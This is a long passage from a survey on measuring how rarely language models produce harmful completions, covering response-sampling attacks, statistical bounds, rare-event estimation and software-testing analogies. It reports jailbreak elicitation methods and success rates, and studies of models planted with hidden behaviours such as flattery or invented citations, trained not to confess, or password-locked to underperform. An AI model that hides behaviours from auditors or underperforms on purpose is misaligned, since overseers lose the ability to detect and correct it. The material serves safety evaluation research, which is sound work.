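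In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) search a smaller tree but add up the probabilities of all its harmful branches, which brings the result closer to ρ. They keep at most two tokens at each of eight steps, so the tree has no more than 256 endings, and they count discarded branches as unknown. With the randomness off, four models gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, but the harmful branches had an average total probability of 0.211 for Mistral 7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. Eight tokens are usually enough to show that a model has begun to comply, but not what it will go on to say. Still, prompts with higher totals tended to produce more harmful answers when the team sampled 100 full responses (rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73).

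### Keeping the responses that differ

*Progressive Diverse Population Sampling*, a method by Hajra and colleagues, saves computing time by dropping repetitive responses before they are finished. It relies on the observation that harmful answers usually differ in meaning from refusals, often within the first few dozen tokens. To produce 64 responses of 512 tokens each, it works as follows.

1. Generate the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses.
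2. Keep 256 of these and extend each by 64 tokens.
3. Keep 64 of those and complete them with another 384 tokens each.

Each time it selects, the method looks for a set of partial responses that are fluent and far apart in meaning. It measures fluency as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. To measure distance, it averages the model's internal activations over each text and compares the angles between the averages. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so the method adds one response at a time, which guarantees a score at least half as high as the best. No judge guides the selection, so the method can keep harmful responses of a kind that a judge would overlook, although a judge still has to count them at the end.

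This schedule generates about 106,000 tokens per prompt, a fifth of the 524,000 needed for 1,024 complete responses. Its measured running time was 8% to 29% of that for full sampling, with the largest savings on long responses. On four models and four benchmarks, the 64 selected responses had at least 97% of the attack success rate of all 1,024. On average, they included a harmful response for 96% of prompts, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary samples and 61% for diverse beam search, an older method that encourages different wording.

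The method deliberately favours unusual responses, so these percentages do not estimate risk in use. Importance sampling corrects for this kind of bias. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used it and could estimate a probability of harmful response (ρ) of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, even though 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

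Varied failures may be more useful than similar ones for repairing a model. Hajra and colleagues retrained a model to avoid the harmful responses that each method found, then tested it with 64 ordinary samples per prompt. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 24% with responses from their method, to 36% with those from ordinary sampling, and to 41% with those from diverse beam search. This is one experiment, and a model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones, so a fuller comparison would also measure how often it refuses harmless requests.

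### Changing the prompt as well

Hajra and colleagues also compared response search with five methods that search for prompts, using Qwen2.5 7B and the AdvBench requests. The prompt searches succeeded on 15% to 48% of requests. Sampling sixteen ordinary responses to each unchanged request succeeded on 49%, and using sixteen selected for diversity succeeded on 71%, in less time. However, the team judged the prompt searches on single responses. When they sampled more responses to the prompts from three of these methods, the methods' success rates rose steadily too.

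Results for Qwen3 32B show why a tester might combine sampling many responses with changing the prompt. Sampling 1,024 responses per request succeeded on only 56% of the AdvBench requests, and 64 diverse responses succeeded on 43%. When a short phrase encouraging compliance was added to every request, a single response with the randomness off succeeded on 64%, 64 ordinary responses on 99% and 64 diverse ones on 100%. Choosing diverse responses hardly mattered once the added phrase had made harmful responses common enough.

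BOA gave similar results on prompts from existing attacks. For one set of attack prompts against Qwen3 8B, the share with a harmful response rose from 13.3% with the randomness off to 46.9% with BOA. Many prompts that an attack's developers would have discarded as failures could therefore produce harmful responses. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) examined how to divide a fixed computing budget between developing attack prompts and sampling responses. They found that spending some of it on extra responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

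### What the starting prompts leave out

Outsiders can repeat a prompt on almost any service, but the more efficient methods need more access. BOA and the tree of Kapoor and colleagues require token probabilities, and Progressive Diverse Population Sampling uses internal activations. Hajra and colleagues suggest using a separate open model to compare responses instead, but have not tested this. All three methods have been tried only on single-turn requests to open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Asif and colleagues' results suggest that repetition also matters for newer commercial agents, but not that these methods would work on them.

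Even with more computing power, the results would still depend on the starting prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a language model reworded 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. For one request about belittling people, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the most harmful rewording. At those rates, a thousand responses to the reworded request have a 78% chance of including a harmful one, while the original would need about 200 billion responses to produce one on average.

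Estimates for many prompts can support forecasts about unseen ones, but only if the unseen prompts resemble those in the sample. For the example model that discloses home addresses only in Portuguese, ρ is zero for every English request, so even a million responses to each would not reveal the disclosures.

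## What can be concluded when a search finds nothing?

When a search finds no harmful completions in a category, it may have looked in the wrong places, or such completions may be too rare to appear in the number of attempts made. Statistics can put an upper bound on how common they are. It is harder to tell whether the search looked in the right places. Some of the best evidence comes from planting failures in a model and checking whether the search finds them.

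### 3,000 tests without a failure

Suppose a tester draws prompts independently from a prompt distribution and takes one completion for each. If the failure rate is 0.1%, 3,000 tests would all pass only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees 3,000 passes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to repeated responses to one prompt.

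After a large number m of passes, the limit is roughly 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A limit of one in a million therefore takes about three million passes in a row. The 95% means that the method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe.

The limit applies only to failures the judge would flag. If the judge catches 80% of harmful completions, 3,000 tests without a flag put the true rate below about 0.125%. If it catches 6%, as one language model did in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

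### Covering a whole list

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extend this reasoning to a list of outputs. Their framework, developed largely at Apple, estimates which outputs a user can steer a model to produce, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Let N be the number of categories, p the smallest probability that the tester cares about, and δ the acceptable chance of error. If the number of independent samples satisfies

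m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample contains a completion from every category whose probability is p or more. The tester can conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that any category missing from the sample is rarer than p.

The proof has four steps.

1. If a category has a probability of at least p, one random completion falls outside it with probability at most 1 − p.
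2. All m completions fall outside it with probability at most (1 − p)^m.
3. The chance that the sample misses at least one of several categories is never more than the sum of the chances of missing each one. This is the *union bound*. With N categories, the sum is at most N(1 − p)^m.
4. Setting N(1 − p)^m ≤ δ and solving for m gives the second term in the formula. The first term is there because a sample needs at least N completions to include N categories.

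For 14 categories, with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.05/14) / log(0.999), or about 5,632 samples. With p at one in a million, it gives about 5.6 million. The number of categories, N, matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm. For the 314 categories of *AIR-Bench 2024* and p = 0.001, 8,741 samples are enough, since every sample counts towards every category.

Cheng and colleagues checked the theorem on Gemma 3 4B by repeating an experiment 200 times. The formula required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough, so in that case it was conservative, but not excessively so. However, their worked example on toxicity scores mistakenly gives 2,204 samples instead of the 5,073 the formula requires. With 2,204 samples, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 12%.

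### The guarantee depends on the prompts

The theorem covers a category only if its probability is at least p under the tester's chosen prompt distribution. The model that discloses home addresses in Portuguese does so in one real request in 5,000, or 0.02%. A sample of 5,632 real requests would miss this category 32% of the time, which is consistent with the theorem because 0.02% is below p. If the tester sampled only English prompts, the category's probability would be zero.

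Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not transfer to a different choice of inputs, and one of their experiments shows why. They asked three small models for text at random levels of formality and gave feedback for up to five turns. None of the models could cover the full range from nearly all starting points when the prompts contained no examples, but two could when the prompts contained five. A tester who had used only prompts without examples would have correctly reported that some levels were rarer than p, but a user with a better prompt could still have reached them.

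This p is also a weaker standard than the threshold for reachability. Reachability depends on the most effective prompt, whereas p is an average over all prompts in the distribution. If one prompt always produces a harmful completion, the category is fully reachable. But if that prompt turns up once in ten million draws and no other prompt works, the category's probability is one in ten million.

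A tester could try to remove the dependence by sampling every possible prompt with equal probability, but there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. If only one of them reached a category, the theorem would require about 5.6 × 10^47 samples to cover a list of 14 categories. No search can try every prompt, although BOA can sometimes find all the likely responses to a single one.

### Kinds of failure that appear once

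The theorem requires a list. *Good–Turing estimation* instead uses the failures a tester has already seen to estimate the chance of meeting a new kind. If f1 kinds of failure appeared exactly once in n independent tests, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about

f1 / n

If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test will show a new kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This is because exactly 12 of the tests showed a kind of failure that was absent from the other 9,999. The next test is drawn from the same distribution, so it should have about the same chance of showing something new.

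If users' requests follow the same distribution as the tests, 0.12% of a million requests a day would be about 1,200 daily failures of kinds that never appeared in the test. The formula does not show what these failures are, how many kinds there are or how much harm they do.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method from ecology to software testing. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal in a survey will belong to a species they have not yet seen. Böhme treats a program's possible inputs as the animals in a forest, and a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates test inputs automatically, as the survey. An input's "species" can be, for example, the path it takes through the program.

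The choice of what counts as a species matters most when a search has found no failures. If only failures count, f1, the number of species seen exactly once, is zero, and so is the estimated chance of finding a new one, even after only ten tests. Böhme's framework instead assigns every input to a species, whether or not it exposes a fault. A new kind of fault would be a new species, so the chance of finding one is at most the chance of finding any new species. A tester of language models could do the same by sorting all completions, including refusals, into clusters. If 40 clusters each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test produces a new cluster would be about 0.4%, and the chance of a new kind of failure would be no higher. This works only if harmful and harmless completions never share a cluster.

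Böhme tested the estimators by fuzzing six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as he ran more tests.

A tester may want more than one example of each category. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines a measure for this purpose. The *blind-spot mass* B(τ) is the total probability of the categories that appear fewer than τ times in a sample. With τ = 1, it is the probability of unseen categories, which Good–Turing estimates. With τ = 5, it could give the share of real requests that fall in categories with fewer than five test prompts.

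Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5, both for data from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. These figures do not test the Good–Turing formula, because they use each category's share of the sample in place of its true probability. This gives unseen categories a probability of zero, so B(1) is always zero. Blind-spot mass also depends on the list of categories. It rose when Pal and colleagues split 14 physical activities into 78 narrower states, although the data had not changed.

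### What two searches both missed

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Testers can apply this method, called *capture-recapture*, to two searches. If the searches find a and b kinds of failure, with c kinds in common, the estimated total number of kinds is a × b / c.

Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it is equally good at finding the failures the first team missed, its 15 are half of the total, so there are about 30 kinds. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

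This works only if the searches are independent. Two teams that have read the same papers will try the same tricks. If 14 of the second team's 15 failures were also on the first team's list, the estimated total would be 21.4. Together the teams would have found 21, so almost no failures would seem to remain. But the overlap would be the same if there were another 100 kinds of failure that neither team's tricks could reach.

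Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by using several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken when the true number was known. In simulations where each log lost records independently, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When records disappeared in blocks of 12 consecutive actions, the interval contained it only 56% of the time. In another test, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that one record could not show at all, and the figure fell to 19%. The interval was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning.

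A live experiment went better. The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%), or 90% if 23 excluded runs are counted as failures. This depended on combining the two activity logs with a record of the state in which the agents left their environment. With the logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. A comparable step for harmful completions would be to pair an automated attack with a very different search, such as one by human experts, though both might still miss the same failures.

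### Searches that learn from their results

Good–Turing and the zero-failure limit assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Most methods of searching for harmful completions break this assumption because they use earlier results to choose the next prompt.

Suppose a search has found 12 kinds of failure only once each. It then tries a small variation of each failure, and every variation fails in the same way as the original. No kind of failure now appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind falls from 0.12% to zero, even though the variations provided no information about unseen kinds. A search that discards near-duplicates can make the estimate too high, because it may record a common kind of failure only once.

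The fuzzer in Böhme's experiments also adapted to its results, and the estimates were still reasonably accurate, but he treats the resulting bias as a problem that needs better methods. There is little reason to assume that the estimates would be as accurate for an attack model that has learned to repeat its most successful attack.

Testers can avoid the problem by separating the search from the measurement. They can train an investigator model, freeze it, and then draw a fresh set of prompts from it. These prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the zero-failure limit and Cheng and colleagues' theorem apply again. If none of 3,000 such prompts elicits a harmful completion, testers can conclude that this investigator succeeds less than about once in 1,000 attempts, although a better investigator might succeed half the time.

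### Estimating events too rare to sample

Direct sampling takes too many runs to measure very rare failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares four methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods were tested on how well they estimated the chance that a small model, with at most four layers, would choose a particular next token after a prompt of random tokens. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran the models on about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found nothing.

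Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for prompts that produce the token, then correct the estimate for oversampling those prompts. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity without finding a prompt that produces the token. The better of these, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), works in three steps.

1. Record the model's internal state just before its output for many ordinary prompts.
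2. Split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combine each first part with every second part. With 65,536 states, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations.
3. Calculate the share of combinations that would produce the token.

Importance sampling was more accurate on average, but its estimate is zero if it finds no successful prompt. QLD can still give a positive estimate in that case. The paper illustrates this advantage with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from the input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

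Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and added a method based on *multilevel splitting*, which divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be divided into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. The method estimates each stage's probability separately and multiplies the estimates.

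Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one token to another. Errors typically spread by a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000, depending on the method and model. The reference values are also uncertain, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, which gives a standard error of 48%.

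The best choice therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Someone worried about a catastrophe may prefer QLD, since an overestimate is safer than wrongly estimating zero. Parulekar and Liu do not claim that their method can certify a model as safe. Like QLD, it can count internal states that no real prompt would produce, and nobody has shown that either method works on large models or on whole answers.

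In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a related method to estimate how often jailbreaks would succeed in a population where a chosen fraction of users are attackers. They score inputs by how closely their representations inside Llama Guard 3 resemble those of known jailbreaks, then estimate the chance of reaching successively higher scores. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. However, the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the true error may be much larger.

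SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the tester stops early, but the guarantee limits only how much the method can overestimate. In safety testing, an estimate that is too low is usually more dangerous. The scores also depend on labelled examples of earlier jailbreaks, so the method is a poor guide to new kinds of failure.

### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the *elicitation probability*, ρ, of each prompt in a small test, which is the chance that one response to that prompt is harmful. They use the highest values to forecast what will happen with many more prompts.

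Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. It assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where the numbers c and k come from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^-8 among 100 prompts and 10^-4 among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10^-2 for the best prompt in 10,000 and 10^-1 for the best in 100,000. A test that samples one response to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find nothing, but a set of 100,000 prompts would probably include one that elicits a harmful output about one time in ten.

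Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a fixed threshold were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven.

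Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or of a keyword within it. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. The method was right 75% of the time when forecasting whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. A developer can therefore use them to predict whether a million similar requests will reveal failures that a thousand did not, but not whether an attacker will succeed by noticing a partial success and building on it.

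### Planting a failure on purpose

Testers can measure the strength of a search more directly by running it on a model with a known failure. Mutation testing, which plants small bugs in software, works on the same principle. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models for this purpose from Llama 3.3 70B in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

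The researchers trained four models to have each behaviour, two on documents that describe it and two on conversations that demonstrate it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

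The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with extra tools. For some tools, a helper model, rather than the agent, wrote a varied set of prompts.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Have the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choose the opening words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
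| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjust the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Adding tools does not necessarily make a search stronger, and some tools made the agent worse. After the honesty adjustment, models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. When given Petri's reports, the agent explored less on its own and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

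A success rate makes it possible to say how much an empty search should reassure someone. Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the search would find it 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After the search finds nothing, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.645) / (0.5 × 0.645 + 0.5) ≈ 39%

With the best tool in the table, it would be about 30%. The search would have to find 99% of such behaviours to bring it down to 1%. These figures make the search look better than it would be in practice, because the agent always made ten guesses, and a real auditor would have to work out which of them, if any, was right.

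Repeating the search helps less than the average success rate suggests. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the behaviour 89% of the time. But some behaviours are much harder to find than others. With chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models, it found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would find it about 28% of the time. Changing the tool helped much more. When a helper wrote text for the model to continue, the agent found opposition to AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs.

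An earlier experiment used planted abilities to test whether further training can bring out what prompting misses. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned the models without the password to try to recover the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of it, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used.

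Fine-tuning changes the model, so it does not show that a user could get the same result with a prompt. But if a little fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability that the search missed, the model probably already had that ability, and a better prompt might bring it out too.

### From planted failures to natural ones

A high success rate on planted behaviours is reassuring only if natural failures are about as easy to find, and AuditBench gives reason to doubt that they are. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the agent rarely discovered this by chatting. In two groups of models, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could have the model write the user's messages. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data contained many such users. This clue came from the training that planted the behaviour, and a failure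 that arose by accident might leave no such clue.

Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops throughout a model's training. In their results, the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a natural failure, so a tester should report results for several planting methods instead of one average.

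Natural failures could also be easier to find in some respects, because AuditBench's models were trained to hide their behaviour and most models with accidental faults were not. But many of the planted behaviours appear in ordinary conversation or whenever a certain subject comes up. A harmful completion that only one prompt in a million elicits is much harder to find, so success on AuditBench is weak evidence that a search would find it.

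Known natural failures provide a more realistic test. One example is the four dangerous behaviours in gpt-oss-120b that PRBO missed and Burzyński and colleagues' curriculum then elicited. A developer could collect such cases by keeping old versions of a model and recording the failures that users and researchers later found in them. The share of these failures that a new search finds, without having seen them, would measure how well it finds natural failures. The search would probably find a smaller share of the failures that remain undiscovered, because the collection would contain only those that somebody had managed to find.

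## What has software testing learned about coverage metrics?

Since the 1970s, software testers have tried to measure how thorough a set of tests is without knowing which bugs it has missed. Their measures are more precise than those for language models, and researchers have checked whether sets of tests with higher scores find more bugs.

### From lines of code to planted bugs

A short program that prices museum tickets can illustrate the main measures. The price starts at £10. The program halves it if the visitor is under 12, then subtracts £6 if the visitor is a member. A child who is a member therefore pays minus £1, which is a bug.

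*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements (roughly, its lines) that the tests execute. Two tests, one for a child who is not a member and one for an adult member, execute every statement in the ticket program, so coverage is 100%. The program returns the correct price both times (£5 and £4), so the tests do not expose the bug.

*Branch coverage* is the share of the possible outcomes of a program's decisions that occur during testing. It is stricter because the tests must also include cases in which a condition is false and the program skips a step. The ticket program has two decisions with two outcomes each, which makes four branches. The same two tests cover all four, so branch coverage is also 100%, but they still don't find the bug.

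*Path coverage* counts complete routes through the program. Two decisions in a row give four paths, and the program takes one of them only when the visitor is both a child and a member, so full path coverage would expose the negative price. But each further decision doubles the number of paths. Thirty decisions give more than a billion, and a loop that can repeat any number of times gives infinitely many. Even full path coverage can miss a bug. Suppose the museum wanted 12-year-olds to pay half price too. Tests with visitors aged 8 and 40 can cover all four paths without revealing that the program charges a 12-year-old too much.

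*Mutation testing* plants small bugs in a program and counts how many of them the tests detect. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as "12 or under" in place of "under 12". A test *kills* a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out *equivalent mutants*, whose change never affects the output. Tests with visitors aged 8 and 40 do not kill the "12 or under" mutant. A tester who notices this will add a test with a 12-year-old and then see that the original program charges the wrong price.

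These definitions follow *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey by Zhu, Hall and May (1997). The survey also describes how, in 1975, the computer scientists Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a test criterion strong enough that any program passing tests that met it would have no errors. Others soon recognised that no computable criterion can guarantee this, and researchers turned to practical approximations.

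A surviving mutant in mutation testing is ambiguous in much the same way as a search that finds nothing. The tests may be too weak to detect the mutant, or it may be equivalent to the original program, and no algorithm can determine which in every case.

### A hundred tests in ten categories

A benchmark with a fixed number of prompts for each harm category uses what software engineers call *partition testing*. The tester divides the possible inputs into categories and draws some tests from each. *Random testing* ignores the categories and draws from all the inputs. If a share θ of all inputs makes the program fail, the chance that n random tests find at least one failure has the same form as for repeated responses to one prompt:

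1 − (1 − θ)^n

If category i has a failure rate of θi and gets ni tests, the chance for partition testing is

1 − Π(1 − θi)^ni

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the categories.

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in simulations and found partition testing only slightly better, which surprised their colleagues. The simulations used 25 or 50 categories of input, with one test for each. In each category, the program had a 2% chance of failing on almost all inputs, and otherwise it failed on fewer than 5%. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests by category. Partition testing seems like it should do much better, because it uses knowledge about the program and cannot skip a category by accident.

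Hamlet and Taylor tried many variations of this simulation in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing, except when they made the failure-prone categories rarer among random inputs, which lowered the figure to 77%. They concluded that partition testing helps only when it puts more tests where failures are likely, so dividing inputs into uniform groups is of little use if the tester doesn't know which groups are likely to fail.

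Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out mathematically when partition testing does better or worse than random testing. As Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) summarise the result in *Proportional sampling strategy*, partition testing does well if it groups failures so that at least one category has a high failure rate, but it can be many times worse than random testing if the failures lie in categories that get too few tests.

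Suppose a tester has 100 tests and ten categories. Nine categories each contain 1% of the inputs, and the tenth contains 91%. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure.

| Where the failures are | 100 random tests | Ten tests per category | Tests in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the inputs in one of the small categories | 39% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1.1% of the inputs in the large category | 63% | 10% | 63% |

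In the first row, the overall failure rate is 0.5%, so 100 random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. Ten tests in the category where half of tests fail find at least one with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. In the second row, failures are about twice as common overall, but equal allocation puts 90 of the 100 tests in categories with no failures.

The last column gives one test to each small category and 91 to the large one. Chen, Tse and Yu describe a proof that this proportional rule never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are, and that no other rule has this property. The proof assumes that the categories do not overlap and that the tester draws inputs uniformly. But the rule gives a rare category only one test, which is too few for a tester who fears a disaster there. Hamlet and Taylor themselves recommend extra tests for possible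 catastrophes, and regard partition testing as the only way to look for them.

Later work was more favourable to partition testing. Gutjahr (1999) showed that comparisons favour random testing when they assume failure rates are known. For example, a tester might run two tests on inputs split evenly between two categories. If each category is known to fail on half its inputs, partition testing (one test per category) and random testing both find a failure 75% of the time. If each category instead has an even chance of always failing or never failing, partition testing still finds a failure 75% of the time, but random testing does so only 62.5% of the time, because both tests may land in the same safe category. Testing a language model is closer to this uncertain case, since the model may refuse one kind of request completely and grant another. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing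 Strategies* (1998) also argues that some earlier conclusions against partition testing were wrong.

Hamlet and Taylor's other objection applies when every test passes. To show that there is at most a 0.1% chance that a failure remains in any of 20 categories, a tester must show that the chance in each one is about 0.005%, which takes many more tests. They call this a "divide and founder" strategy. The longer list of harm categories had the same drawback, though Hamlet and Taylor doubt whether their model describes real testing well.

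### Starting from a program's outputs

These formulas assume that the tester can draw inputs from any category at will. This is easy when categories are defined by the request, since anyone can write ten requests about fraud. But when a category is defined by the output, such as a model disclosing a home address, the tester can't draw ten random inputs from it, because the purpose of the search is to find one.

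A theorem by Hamlet and Taylor illustrates the difficulty. They group a program's inputs by both the output the program should produce and the output it does produce. For a program that names types of triangle, one group might contain the isosceles triangles that the program calls isosceles, and another the isosceles triangles that it calls equilateral. The program is correct if and only if every group where the two outputs differ is empty. Testing one input from each nonempty group would therefore show whether the program is correct.

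However, the tester doesn't know which of the mismatched groups have members, and failing to pick an input from one of them doesn't prove that the group is empty. Hamlet and Taylor call the partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". A harm category is defined the same way, as the cases in which the policy requires a safe completion and the model gives a harmful one.

The partition formula can still describe a search if ni is the number of attempts aimed at category i and θi is the share of those attempts that succeed. If the attempts are independent, the formula gives the chance of finding at least one harmful completion. As with other search results, θi depends on the attacker as well as the model. Jailbreak-Zero's equal budgets correspond to the middle column of the table. The safer proportional rule can't be used because nobody knows what share of all possible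 inputs leads to each kind of harmful completion.

Testers can also use outputs to judge a set of ordinary tests. Alshahwan and Harman suggested making outputs more diverse in *Augmenting test suites effectiveness by increasing output diversity* (2012). In *Coverage and fault detection of the output-uniqueness test selection criteria* (2014), they studied *output uniqueness*, a criterion that favours tests whose outputs differ from those of the other tests and requires no access to the code. Alshahwan's *Output Diversity as a Test Selection Criterion* reports results for six web applications. Output uniqueness had an average correlation of 0.85 with statement coverage, 0.83 with branch coverage and 0.97 with path coverage. It found 92% of the real faults that branch coverage found, and a further 47% that such structural techniques had missed.

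The result is encouraging for output-based testing because the outputs alone provided most of the information in the structural measures, plus some that those measures lacked. But it comes from only six programs, and the criterion does not transfer directly to language models. A model that samples its words at random can refuse the same request in a thousand wordings, and each would count as a unique output, so the tester would first have to group completions by meaning.

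*Output sampling for output diversity in automatic unit test generation* (Menéndez, Boreale and colleagues, 2020) presents OutGen, a tool that works back from outputs to inputs. Its advantage is clearest when a program gives the same output for most inputs. For example, a program might read a string and return the day of the week if the string is a valid date, and "invalid" otherwise. Almost all random strings produce "invalid", so random tests rarely reach the calendar calculations. Tests spread evenly over the eight possible outputs would reach them immediately. Testing a model with random harmful requests has a similar problem when the model refuses nearly all of them.

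OutGen translates the program into a logical formula that relates its inputs to its outputs. It then uses universal hashing, a method of scattering values evenly at random, to choose inputs whose outputs are spread uniformly. On programs from three collections, the resulting tests had average mutation scores of up to 92%, and 70% of the test sets detected the program's defect. The largest improvements over other methods were 4,150% in mutation score and 963% in bug detection, but these are a poor guide to typical improvements.

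OutGen is the closest software testing comes to searching from a harmful completion back to a prompt that produces it. It works because it tests units of code small enough for a program to calculate the inputs by solving the formula. Nobody can do this for a language model with billions of weights. Investigator models are a substitute, but they guess at prompts rather than calculating them.

### Does higher coverage mean finding more bugs?

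A coverage score is useful as a grade only if test sets with higher scores find more bugs. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known challenge to the assumption that they do. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' own tests for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. The subsets had fixed sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on. For each subset, they measured coverage and the share of mutants (copies of the program with small, deliberately introduced faults) that the tests detected.

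Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how many mutants, or copies of a program with small deliberate faults, each test set detected. When they ignored the size of the sets, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants detected ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. But larger sets cover more code and detect more mutants. When they compared only sets of the same size, the correlation always fell. It dropped from about 0.85 to almost zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

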